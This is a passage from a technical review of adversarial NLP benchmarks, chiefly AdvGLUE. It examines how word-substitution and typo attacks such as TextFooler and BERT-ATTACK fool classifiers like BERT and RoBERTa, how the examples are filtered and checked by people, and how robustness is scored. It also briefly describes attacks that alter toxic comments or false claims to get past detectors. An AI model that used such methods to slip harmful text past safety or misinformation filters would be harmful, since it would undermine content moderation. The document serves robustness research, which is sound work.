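The last row affects how to interpret the others, because in rounds 2 and 3 RoBERTa did only 2.6 and 1.6 percentage points better with the premise than without it, even though the task is to judge what follows from the premise. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore seems to come from patterns in how people phrase hypotheses. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gain from the premise to the difficulty of the test sets rather than to poor training data, because RoBERTa trained only on ANLI still reached about 86% on MNLI.

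The zero in the first row is the score of the BERT model that the writers attacked in round 1. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports smaller experiments on ANLI and another dataset, in which collecting examples this way lowered scores generally but lowered the attacked model's scores most.

ANLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so AdvGLUE can add ANLI examples to the MNLI test without changing their format. One premise describes Kamila Filipcikova, a Slovak fashion model who appeared twice on the cover of *Vogue Italia*. The hypothesis is "Filipcikova lives in Italy." The correct label is "neutral", but AdvGLUE's surrogate models predicted "contradiction".

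### CheckList: templates for a single ability

The simplest tests in CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, use templates such as this one for negation:

I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

Suppose the lists contain two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). A program combines them in every possible way, which gives twelve sentences:

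| Negation and verb | Food | Flight | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't love | I didn't love the food. | I didn't love the flight. | I didn't love the service. |
| didn't like | I didn't like the food. | I didn't like the flight. | I didn't like the service. |
| can't say I love | I can't say I love the food. | I can't say I love the flight. | I can't say I love the service. |
| can't say I like | I can't say I like the food. | I can't say I like the flight. | I can't say I like the service. |

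All twelve sentences are negative, though each contains a word of praise. The variety matters because a model may handle "didn't" but not "can't say I". In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used this template with longer lists to test Google's commercial sentiment service, which got 76.4% of the sentences wrong.

Ordinary test data can hide a model's weakness in handling negation. About 18% of the sentences in the SST-2 validation set contain some form of negation, and BERT and RoBERTa classified 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly. But when neutral words separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great," BERT got 74.0% wrong and RoBERTa 30.2%. The film reviews in SST-2 presumably contain other clues that let a model classify a sentence correctly even if it misses the negation.

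Other templates test whether a model understands order in time. "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" should count as positive, because the present opinion matters more than the past one. BERT failed 18.8% of these tests and RoBERTa 11.0%, while three commercial services failed between 36.6% and 42.2% of them.

AdvGLUE uses the negation and time tests for three tasks:

| Task | Test examples | Example | Correct label |
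|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 158 | "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." | Positive |
| QQP | 65 | "Is Alfred Kennedy an analyst?" / "Is Alfred Kennedy becoming an analyst?" | Not equivalent |
| QNLI | 80 | "What is Tony's profession?" / "Both Tony and Marilyn were executives, but there was a change in Marilyn …" | True |

The conversion to SST-2 mostly means writing about films instead of airlines, but the conversion to QNLI makes the test easier. The rest of the sentence about Tony and Marilyn says that Marilyn is now an assistant. A reading comprehension system would have to determine which of the two changed jobs, whereas a QNLI model only has to decide whether the sentence states Tony's profession, so "True" would be correct whether he was an executive or an assistant.

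### The stress tests: rules for numerical reasoning

Naik and colleagues chose what to test by studying 200 mistakes made by a strong natural language inference model. They wrote the tautologies that AdvGLUE appends to hypotheses, as well as rules that generate tests of antonyms and numbers. Of these two kinds of generated tests, AdvGLUE includes only the number tests.

The premises come from algebra problems. Naik and colleagues discarded the complicated problems and kept about 2,500 sentences that contain a number and name a person, place or organisation. One is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags." The rules produce a pair for each label:

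- For entailment, the program changes a number and puts "more than" or "less than" in front of it, whichever makes the statement true. Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement.
- For contradiction, it either changes a number without adding anything or adds "more than" or "less than" to the original number. This could produce the statement that Tim has more than 350 pounds.
- For neutral, it swaps the premise and hypothesis of the entailment pair. If we know only that Tim has less than 750 pounds, we can't tell whether he has 350.

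This produced 7,596 pairs. Three annotators checked 100 of them. At least two agreed with the automatic label for 91%, and at least two considered the reasoning trivial for 98%. Six models that scored between 63.5% and 74.8% on ordinary MNLI data scored between 21.2% and 31.3% on these pairs, below the 33% expected from guessing. Naik and colleagues compared the best and worst of the six and found that 78.3% of their shared errors were wrong answers of "entailment". The likely reason is that the premise and hypothesis share almost all their words.

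Newer models soon did better. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 62.1% on the number tests without ANLI training and 80.6% with it.

### How AdvGLUE samples these collections

Wang and colleagues did not put these examples through the filters they used for most of the automatic attacks, because people had already checked or designed them. They drew as many examples from each collection as an automatic attack contributed on average after filtering, so that each source would have a similar weight. They then randomly assigned 90% of the examples to the test set and 10% to the development set.

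The resulting samples seem harder than the collections they came from. RoBERTa scored 28.4% on AdvGLUE's 194 number tests, compared with 62.1% on the full set without ANLI training. It scored 16.6% on AdvGLUE's 193 ANLI examples, compared with 31.1% on the full ANLI test set. The RoBERTa models were trained differently, which may explain part of the difference. The samples may also contain a disproportionate number of examples that the surrogate models got wrong, but Wang and colleagues do not describe any such selection.

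### Hard examples and perturbed examples

When a model correctly classifies the sentence with "bubble" but not the one with "bybble", we know that the typo caused the error. The sentence with "bybble" is a *perturbed example*, made by altering a source sentence. The hypothesis that Filipcikova lives in Italy is a *hard example*, which has no easier original. A wrong answer to it shows that the model can't make this inference. Hard examples have no attack success rate, because there is no earlier correct answer to overturn.

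The examples in AdvSQuAD are perturbed examples, since each altered paragraph has an original. AdvGLUE removes the paragraph from these examples, which makes them hard examples instead of perturbed ones.

AdvGLUE combines examples from the four collections in this section with examples made by word-level attacks, and reports a single score for each task. The four collections supply 21% of its MNLI test examples, 15% for QQP, 14% for QNLI, 11% for SST-2 and none for RTE. Models tend to get these examples wrong more often. DeBERTa, which had the highest average score in the AdvGLUE paper, scored between 62.5% and 74.9% on the five types of word-level attack, but 54.4% on AdvSQuAD, 52.1% on the number tests, 45.1% on CheckList and 22.8% on ANLI. Part of the drop in scores from GLUE to AdvGLUE therefore occurs because AdvGLUE includes harder questions.

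Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarially built test sets in general guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. A narrower objection to AdvGLUE is that many of these examples are not attacks. A model's failure to understand "used to" is weak evidence of whether someone could change its correct answers by editing the input. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves say that CheckList can't be used directly to study worst-case security problems.

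Naik and colleagues tested both competence, such as reasoning about numbers, and resistance to distraction, because understanding requires both. A classifier that ignores the word "not" would call "I did not love the food" positive, and it would still do so if someone misspelled "food" or replaced it with "meal". An attack success rate would not reveal this error, because it counts only inputs that the model first answered correctly. Finding it requires sentences where a small difference in wording changes the right answer. Contrast sets and counterfactual reviews, in which people edit a text just enough to change its label, serve the same purpose.

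Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) say in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* that an adversarial dataset should contain examples on which people do well and models do not. This criterion doesn't depend on a source sentence. ANLI and CheckList can both meet it, but only until models do as well as people.

The reply is convincing for a test of language understanding, but it doesn't justify averaging the two kinds of example to measure how well a model resists attack. A model could raise its AdvGLUE score by getting better at arithmetic while remaining just as vulnerable to typos. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy separately for each source, so readers can see where a model has improved.

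## How candidate examples are filtered and checked

An attack program counts an altered sentence as a success if the surrogate model changes its answer, even if the sentence's meaning has changed. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the output of eight attack methods, five that change words and three that rewrite sentences, through two automatic filters and then had crowd workers check what remained. Roughly one example in ten passed every stage. According to the abstract of the AdvGLUE paper, around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled people, but the automatic filters had removed most of these before anyone read them.

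### The automatic filters

The first filter tests whether an example transfers between models. Wang and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and the RoBERTa ensemble separately, and kept an example made against one only if it also fooled the other two. They did this to find weaknesses that several models share, but the filter can also favour models that differ from these three.

Selecting examples that transfer between models does not ensure that they are valid, and may even favour invalid ones. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, all three models will probably answer "negative", which is correct, but they will count as fooled because the example keeps its original label.

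The second filter is meant to preserve meaning. For word-level attacks, it discards any example in which more than 15% of the words have changed. A sentence of six words or fewer therefore can't have even one word changed, since one word in six is 16.7%. The filter only counts changed words, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless typo from a change that reverses the sentence's meaning.

For rewritten sentences, the filter uses BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, comparing them by context-dependent vectors. Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring examples from each attack but do not give a cut-off. Changing a single number should hardly affect the score, which may be why the question about learning MMA passed the filter with 24 in place of 26. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of attacks on sentiment classifiers, also used automatic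 measures of quality. These measures did not assess whether the sentiment had stayed the same, so the researchers asked crowd workers to judge it.

### The human check

For each task, Wang and colleagues had 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, label 20 ordinary GLUE examples. The workers saw the correct answer after each one, and those who got at least 85% right could continue. Seventy qualified for sentiment, but only 33 for MNLI.

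The qualified workers then labelled adversarial examples in batches of ten, all made by the same attack. Five workers labelled each example, and it entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label. Examples that met this standard could contain typos and bad grammar.

This procedure checks only the label, which is one part of the meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a similar check, in which five workers each rated the sentiment or toxicity of 5,581 examples. It describes label preservation as a narrow aspect of preserving meaning. Checking the label is still the appropriate test for a benchmark that scores only labels.

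Some ambiguous sentences will pass by luck even when four votes out of five are required. If five people guessed between two labels, at least four would pick the original one in 6 of 32 cases, or 19%. With MNLI's three labels, the figure is 4.5%.

### Following 100 candidates

Wang and colleagues summarise the losses with a *filter rate*:

filter rate = 1 − (curated attack success rate ÷ attack success rate)

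The curated rate counts an attack as successful only if its example reached the final dataset. On SST-2, TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.38% of the sentences they had first classified correctly, but its curated rate was 8.97%. The filter rate, or the share of successful attacks that curation removed, is therefore 1 − 8.97 ÷ 95.38, or about 90.6%.

Suppose we start with 100 of TextFooler's successful examples. Of these, 64 fail to fool both of the other surrogates, and another 11 change too many words. The workers see the remaining 25. On 11 of those, fewer than four workers agree, and on 5 they agree on a label other than the original. The remaining 9 enter AdvGLUE.

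The table gives the same breakdown for all five word-level attacks on SST-2. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Attack | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Fewer than four workers agreed | Workers agreed on another label | Kept | Share rejected among examples that workers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 63% |
| SememePSO | 58.9% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 65% |
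| BERT-ATTACK | 66.9% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 52% |
| CompAttack | 53.6% | 19.9% | 9.9% | 3.2% | 13.4% | 50% |
| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 22% |

The filter rate doesn't measure how many examples are invalid. TextBugger and TextFooler have almost the same filter rate, about 90%, but workers rejected 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw and 63% of the TextFooler ones.

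The 90% in the abstract is wrong as a statement about meaning or human judgement, because the body of the paper attributes the removal of around 60% to 80% of examples to low transfer and too many changed words. The averages in its appendix are slightly higher, between 77% and 85% depending on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless repeats the claim that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or divided the annotators, and reports reaching the same conclusion in its own work on Tibetan.

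Human workers rejected between 53% (SST-2) and 71% (MNLI) of the examples they saw, averaged over the five word-level attacks. This range may not hold for the examples they never saw. Workers would probably have rejected more of those with more changed words, but they may have rejected fewer of those that fooled only one model, since an edit that changes the correct answer should affect all three models.

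Some rejections had causes other than the attacks. The majority vote of the qualified workers differed from the official label on 5% of unaltered SST-2 examples and 15% of unaltered MNLI examples, so the same check would also have discarded some ordinary GLUE sentences.

### Agreement and human accuracy

To measure how far the annotators agreed, Wang and colleagues use *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

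κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label, averaged over all examples. *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often the annotators used each label overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so *P* is 0.6. If every example in a dataset split this way and the two labels were equally common, *P*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Wang and colleagues call kappa values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and those from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

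They also report a "human accuracy" for the finished dataset. For each example, they picked one of the five annotators at random and compared that person's label with the majority label. The next table compares these figures with the same workers' accuracy on 100 ordinary GLUE examples per task, measured against the official labels.

| Task | Accuracy of one worker, ordinary text | "Human accuracy", AdvGLUE | Kappa, ordinary text | Kappa, attacked text before curation | Kappa, attacked text after curation |
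|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.2% | 87% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNLI | 80.4% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| RTE | 85.8% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | 85.6% | 85% | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| QQP | 86.4% | 89% | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

On MNLI, RTE and QQP, people seem to do better on adversarial text than on ordinary text. This is largely because of how human accuracy was calculated, and probably not because the attacks made the tasks easier. The annotator being tested is compared with a majority vote that includes their own answer, and the filter had already removed every example on which fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. An annotator picked at random therefore matches the majority every time on a unanimous example and 80% of the time on a four-to-one split, so the expected human accuracy can't fall below 80%, however confusing the sentences are.

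If all five annotators had tossed a coin for every sentence, with two equally common labels, one sixth of the sentences that passed the filter would have unanimous labels and the rest would be split four to one. Human accuracy on this measure would be 83% and kappa would be 0.33. The real figures for QNLI, 85% and 0.44, are not far above that. The annotators surely did better than coin tosses, but these two figures are poor evidence of it.

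A few of the reported accuracies are below 80%, such as 78% for T3 on SST-2. This can happen by chance, because the calculation uses only one randomly chosen annotator per example. The lowest, 50% for AdvFever on SST-2, seems to be based on about two sentences per surrogate, since only 0.23% of AdvFever's attacks on that task passed curation.

Kappa values from before curation are more informative because the human filter hadn't yet removed the disagreements. Kappa fell from 0.74 on ordinary film-review sentences (SST-2) to 0.26 on attacked ones, and from 0.68 to 0.11 on QNLI. This is the paper's best evidence that the attacks confuse people, although it covers only examples that had passed the automatic filters. Even after curation, agreement on SST-2, QNLI and QQP remained lower than on ordinary text.

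A fairer estimate of human accuracy would come from new annotators, who had no part in choosing the examples, labelling the finished set.

### Stricter constraints during the attack

Researchers can stop an attack from producing bad examples instead of discarding them afterwards. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tried this with the TextFooler attack in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They list four kinds of constraint that an adversarial example might have to meet: keeping the meaning, keeping the grammar, changing few characters, or not looking altered. Which of these matter depends on the attack's purpose. For instance, a plagiarised essay meant to get past a checker needs good grammar, but an insult can still work when misspelled.

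Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves both meaning and grammar. To test this, Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that they proposed. For 50% of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. People shown a mixture of original and altered film-review sentences identified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

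In one of these examples, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and the prediction went from negative to positive. The edit changes one word in eight, so it would pass AdvGLUE's 15% limit.

The researchers then built a stricter version called TFAdjusted, which uses the same search method. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. They based both thresholds on human ratings. The attacks below are all against BERT.

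| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | Meaning preserved, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
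| MNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the drop. On the film-review sentences, removing that limit alone raised TFAdjusted's success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on text similarity instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check instead raised it only to 11.6%.

Some of the lost examples may have been valid, because any fixed threshold also rejects some good replacements. TFAdjusted blocked the "just memorable" edit, but it also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which is arguably valid. The strict attack still found real errors. For example, BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive when "Skip the film and buy the Philip Glass soundtrack CD" became "Skip the films …".

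Loose constraints can also make one attack look better than another. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often. Its success rate was 95.0% under the loose constraints and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

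### Same meaning or same label

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, applied a harsher test. They showed raters a short text fragment with a single replaced word highlighted and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-ATTACK's had an average rating above "somewhat agree".

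They then counted an attacked text as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and treated the replacements as independent. If 24% of single replacements are valid, a text with three has a probability of 0.24³, or 1.4%, of being valid. Averaging over the numbers of words the attacks changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful examples and less than 2% of BERT-ATTACK's preserve the meaning.

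People can usually still tell whether a review attacked by TextFooler is positive or negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people label the sentiment of original and attacked reviews. The labels matched the official ones for 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of TextFooler's examples, a difference that was not statistically significant. They matched less often for other attacks, at 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK, 63.5% for the swarm search behind SememePSO, and 55.4%, close to guessing, for two other attacks that take replacements from language models.

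The estimates of 4% and 86% for TextFooler are compatible because one measures whether substitutions preserve meaning and the other whether examples keep their label. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" changes what a critic said, but the review may remain negative. A sentiment benchmark needs examples that keep their label, and by that standard Hauser and colleagues overstate how many are useless. Their result does undermine the claim that these attacks merely swap synonyms.

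AdvGLUE's workers were less sure about TextFooler's examples than the participants in the 2023 survey were. Length may be one reason, since a long review contains many other clues to the writer's opinion and SST-2 contains only single sentences. The transfer filter may also have selected the more ambiguous examples.

Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because texts that share most of their words will seem similar even if one word reverses the meaning. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and judged at least 85% of them acceptable. But these prompts are instructions to a language model, and readers can probably recognise an instruction despite a few odd words, so the result is weak evidence that altered reviews would also be acceptable.

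### Newer filters and model judges

For their Tibetan benchmark, Cao and colleagues first discarded texts in which the number of character edits exceeded 10% of the text's length. Three annotators then scored how acceptable each remaining text was, based on its similarity to the original in appearance and meaning, and only texts that all three scored 4 or 5 out of 5 were kept. This agreement requirement is stricter than AdvGLUE's, but a 4 allows slight changes in meaning, and the annotators did not label the altered text independently.

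*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) collected insults and other toxic comments that attack programs had altered so that toxicity detectors would classify them as harmless. Changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead" leaves a comment insulting, but changing "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" removes the insult. The filters kept 264,672 of 936,742 examples, or 28%.

Unlike the AdvGLUE team, they also had people label a random sample of 200 examples from before the filtering and after each step. In the unfiltered sample, 88.5% were still toxic. The share of invalid examples was therefore about 11%, far below the filter rate of 72%. Half of the original examples were duplicates.

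The last of these filters used a prompted Mistral model, whose accuracy was 76%, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, and kept an example only if both classified it as toxic. This raised the share of toxic examples from 88.0% to 94.2% but removed about 137,000 examples. Based on the samples, roughly three quarters of these were toxic and therefore valid. The two models may have misclassified some of them for the same reason the original detectors did, in which case the filter removed some of the most useful examples.

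Model judges are cheap, and on ordinary text they can agree with experts better than crowd workers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used material from 14 papers and found that language models agreed with the human coders more closely than crowd workers did in 11 of them. Average agreement was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for crowd workers on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators on a given task.

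A model that judges ordinary text accurately may still misjudge text designed to fool models. *LBA* (2026), which presents a new word-substitution attack, uses GPT-4o to judge whether attacked texts keep their meaning and read fluently. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the unaltered film reviews correctly, but when its answer changes for an attacked review, we can't tell from that alone whether the meaning changed or the attack also fooled GPT-4o.

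Using several measures may help. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which rewrites false claims to evade misinformation detectors, combines measures of overall similarity with a language model that checks whether the rewrite keeps the central assertion, because no single measure was enough. Human annotators agreed perfectly on whether the rewritten claims were coherent, but agreed less on whether they were equivalent in meaning to the originals (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61).

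Some researchers still rely on the design of their edits to keep labels correct instead of checking each edited example. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examines how noisy text affects four language models that judge bias. Its rules change only spelling and punctuation, so the researchers assume the original labels still apply. They acknowledge that they did not verify this for each altered text.

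## Scoring fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier assigns each test sentence one of a few labels, so researchers score it by counting right and wrong answers. They turn these counts into five measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five measures

Suppose that researchers make one adversarial example from each of 200 source sentences. A model classifies 180 of the source sentences correctly. After the alterations, it gets 72 of those 180 wrong, but it happens to get 6 of the other 20 right. With these invented numbers, the measures are:

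| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Correct source sentences ÷ all source sentences | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| Robust accuracy | Correct adversarial examples ÷ all adversarial examples | (108 + 6) ÷ 200 = 57% |
| Attack success rate | Sentences first right and then wrong ÷ sentences first right | 72 ÷ 180 = 40% |
| Performance drop | Clean accuracy − robust accuracy | 90 − 57 = 33 points |
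| Performance drop rate | Performance drop ÷ clean accuracy | 33 ÷ 90 = 36.7% |

The attack success rate and the drop rate differ here only because six answers changed from wrong to right. If those six had stayed wrong, both rates would be 40%.

The AdvGLUE paper prints the attack success rate (ASR) as a sum of fractions, one for each source sentence *x* with correct label *y*:

ASR = Σ ( 𝟙[*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*] ÷ 𝟙[*f*(*x*) = *y*] )

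Here *f* is the model, *A*(*x*) is the altered sentence, and 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the model was wrong about the source sentence, the formula divides by zero. Even if the model was right about every source sentence, the sum would be the number of successful attacks rather than a rate. Wang and colleagues must have meant a ratio of two sums:

ASR = Σ ( 𝟙[*f*(*x*) = *y*] · 𝟙[*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*] ) ÷ Σ 𝟙[*f*(*x*) = *y*]

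The rates they report are all ordinary percentages, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), adversarial training seemed to protect a text-retrieval model much better against a short search than against a longer one. The rate also depends on what counts as success. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if it also gets past a detector for altered text, which reduced one attack's success rate on MNLI from 94.9% to 6%. A detector could bring the rate to zero by rejecting every input, so the paper also measures how often the detector rejects genuine text.

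### When the measures disagree

Robust accuracy and performance drop can rank two models in opposite orders, as with these hypothetical ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Performance drop | 35 points | 25 points |
| Performance drop rate | 36.8% | 31.3% |

Model B's accuracy drops less, but Model A gives more correct answers on both kinds of text, so someone choosing between them would normally prefer Model A. The drop is more useful for measuring how much a particular alteration harms one model.

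A small drop can also come from a poor model. A program that labels every review "positive" never changes its answer, so no attack can lower its accuracy. On a set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its clean and robust accuracy are both 50% and its drop is zero. Reports should therefore always give a drop alongside the accuracy it was calculated from.

### The AdvGLUE results of 2021

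In 2021, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six standard models on GLUE's training data and tested them on both benchmarks. One of them, ALBERT, is a variant of BERT that reuses the same parameters in several layers.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Drop (points) | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 | 34.3% |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 | 35.5% |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 | 37.1% |
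| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 | 45.1% |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 | 55.2% |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 | 60.7% |

BERT scored below chance on every task, partly because AdvGLUE's makers had selected examples that another copy of BERT misclassified. GLUE scores predicted AdvGLUE scores poorly. ELECTRA had the highest average of the six models on GLUE but ranked fifth on AdvGLUE.

ELECTRA scored lower than BERT on two tasks, with 23.0% against 40.5% on RTE and about 17% against about 28% on MNLI. Transfer from the surrogate models alone doesn't explain these gaps. RTE has only two labels, so reversing all of ELECTRA's answers would have given it 77%. A mix-up in the order of the labels could produce such a result, although nothing in the paper confirms one.

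The averages give each task equal weight, so one of the 304 RTE examples counts about six times as much as one of the 1,864 MNLI examples. They also mix accuracy with F1, because the QQP score is the mean of the two. F1 combines the share of "equivalent" answers that are correct with the share of equivalent pairs that the model identifies.

The label counts in the AdvGLUE paper provide a useful baseline, the score of a program that ignores its input and always answers "positive" for SST-2, "entailment" for MNLI, "not entailment" for RTE, "false" for QNLI and "equivalent" for QQP. This program would average about 50.5 on AdvGLUE, roughly the same as RoBERTa, and about 45.9 on GLUE. Its performance drop would therefore be negative, which is better than the drop of every real model.

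The drops in the table are approximate because the GLUE averages come from the complete development sets rather than from the source sentences behind AdvGLUE. The attack programs started only from sentences that a surrogate classified correctly, so models such as RoBERTa probably did better on those sentences than on GLUE as a whole. About 15% of the AdvGLUE examples have no source sentence in GLUE. Researchers can make a closer comparison with the development set that the AdvGLUE team released in March 2023, which includes the original sentences.

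### Three robust training methods

Wang and colleagues also tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT, three fine-tuning methods meant to make models more robust. All three make small changes to word vectors during training, so they don't need to find real replacement words.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use a form of *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make it fail. The standard version looks for model parameters *θ* that minimise the average of this quantity over the training examples:

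max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*X* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)

*X* is the word vectors of a sentence, *δ* is a shift no larger than *ε*, and *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model's answer fits the correct label *y*. The model has to answer correctly even after the most harmful small shift. FreeLB adjusts the shift in several steps, each of which increases the loss. It records how the parameters should change at each step, then updates them once using the average.

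Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and say they leave the security benefits aside. They describe shifts in word vectors as a stronger attack than edits to words, because a shift can reach points that match no real word. This holds only if the edit also falls within the permitted distance, and a typo or an unusual synonym may move the vectors beyond that distance.

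*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. The first is large if a small shift in the word vectors changes the model's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The second keeps each training update from changing the predictions too much. In tests with a small BERT model on ordinary MNLI, SMART raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%. Removing the first penalty lowered accuracy to 84.8%, and removing the second lowered it to 85.4%.

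*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The method limits how much the word vectors reveal about the exact input words, in the hope of discarding details that an attacker could exploit. It also ties the vector for the whole sentence more closely to words that have a moderate effect on the loss, on the view that the most sensitive words are easy to attack and the least sensitive ones, such as punctuation, carry little meaning.

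On AdvGLUE, only SMART produced a clear gain, and only with RoBERTa:

| Method | Base model | GLUE, base model → method | AdvGLUE, base model → method | Change on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | RoBERTa | 91.44 → 92.62 | 50.21 → 53.71 | +3.50 |
| FreeLB | RoBERTa | 91.44 → 92.28 | 50.21 → 50.47 | +0.26 |
| InfoBERT | RoBERTa | 91.44 → 89.06 | 50.21 → 46.04 | −4.17 |
| SMART | BERT | 85.76 → 85.70 | 33.68 → 30.29 | −3.39 |

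The AdvGLUE paper reports a gain of 3.71 points for SMART in its text, but the scores in its table differ by 3.50. The two rankings disagree on FreeLB, which has slightly higher robust accuracy than plain RoBERTa but also a slightly larger drop (41.81 points against 41.23).

SMART's gain depends on RTE, the smallest task, where it raised RoBERTa's score from 45.4% to 70.4%. On the other four tasks, SMART averaged 49.5 and plain RoBERTa 51.4. The comparison also favours the robust methods, because the AdvGLUE team tried several training settings for each of them and reported the best result. The team took AdvGLUE test scores into account when choosing InfoBERT's settings, but InfoBERT still scored lower than plain RoBERTa.

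InfoBERT had done much better in its own paper. On examples that TextFooler had made from MNLI to fool RoBERTa, plain RoBERTa scored 24.9% and the InfoBERT version 50.3%, but on examples made to fool BERT, they scored 68.1% and 69.8%. The BERT versions follow the same pattern. Plain BERT scored 0.0% and its InfoBERT version 43.5% on examples made to fool BERT, but they scored 57.0% and 57.2% on examples made to fool RoBERTa. The large gains appear only where the baseline is the kind of model that the attacker targeted, so some of InfoBERT's advantage may come simply from being a different model from the one attacked.

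The paper's other results are harder to dismiss. Using only ordinary inference data for training, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the ANLI test sets from 33.2% to 36.2%. It also raised the F1 score from 72.9 to 78.5 on reading passages to which Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences. Neither gain carried over to AdvGLUE as a whole.

### Results by type of attack

For each source of examples, Wang and colleagues average each model's accuracy over the tasks that use that source. The middle column below shows the mean of these averages across all ten models.

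| Source of examples | Average of ten models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 58.0% | ALBERT, 73.5% |
| TextFooler | 54.9% | ALBERT, 66.7% |
| SememePSO | 54.8% | ALBERT, 70.4% |
| TextBugger | 54.3% | DeBERTa, 74.9% |
| CompAttack | 51.7% | DeBERTa, 62.5% |
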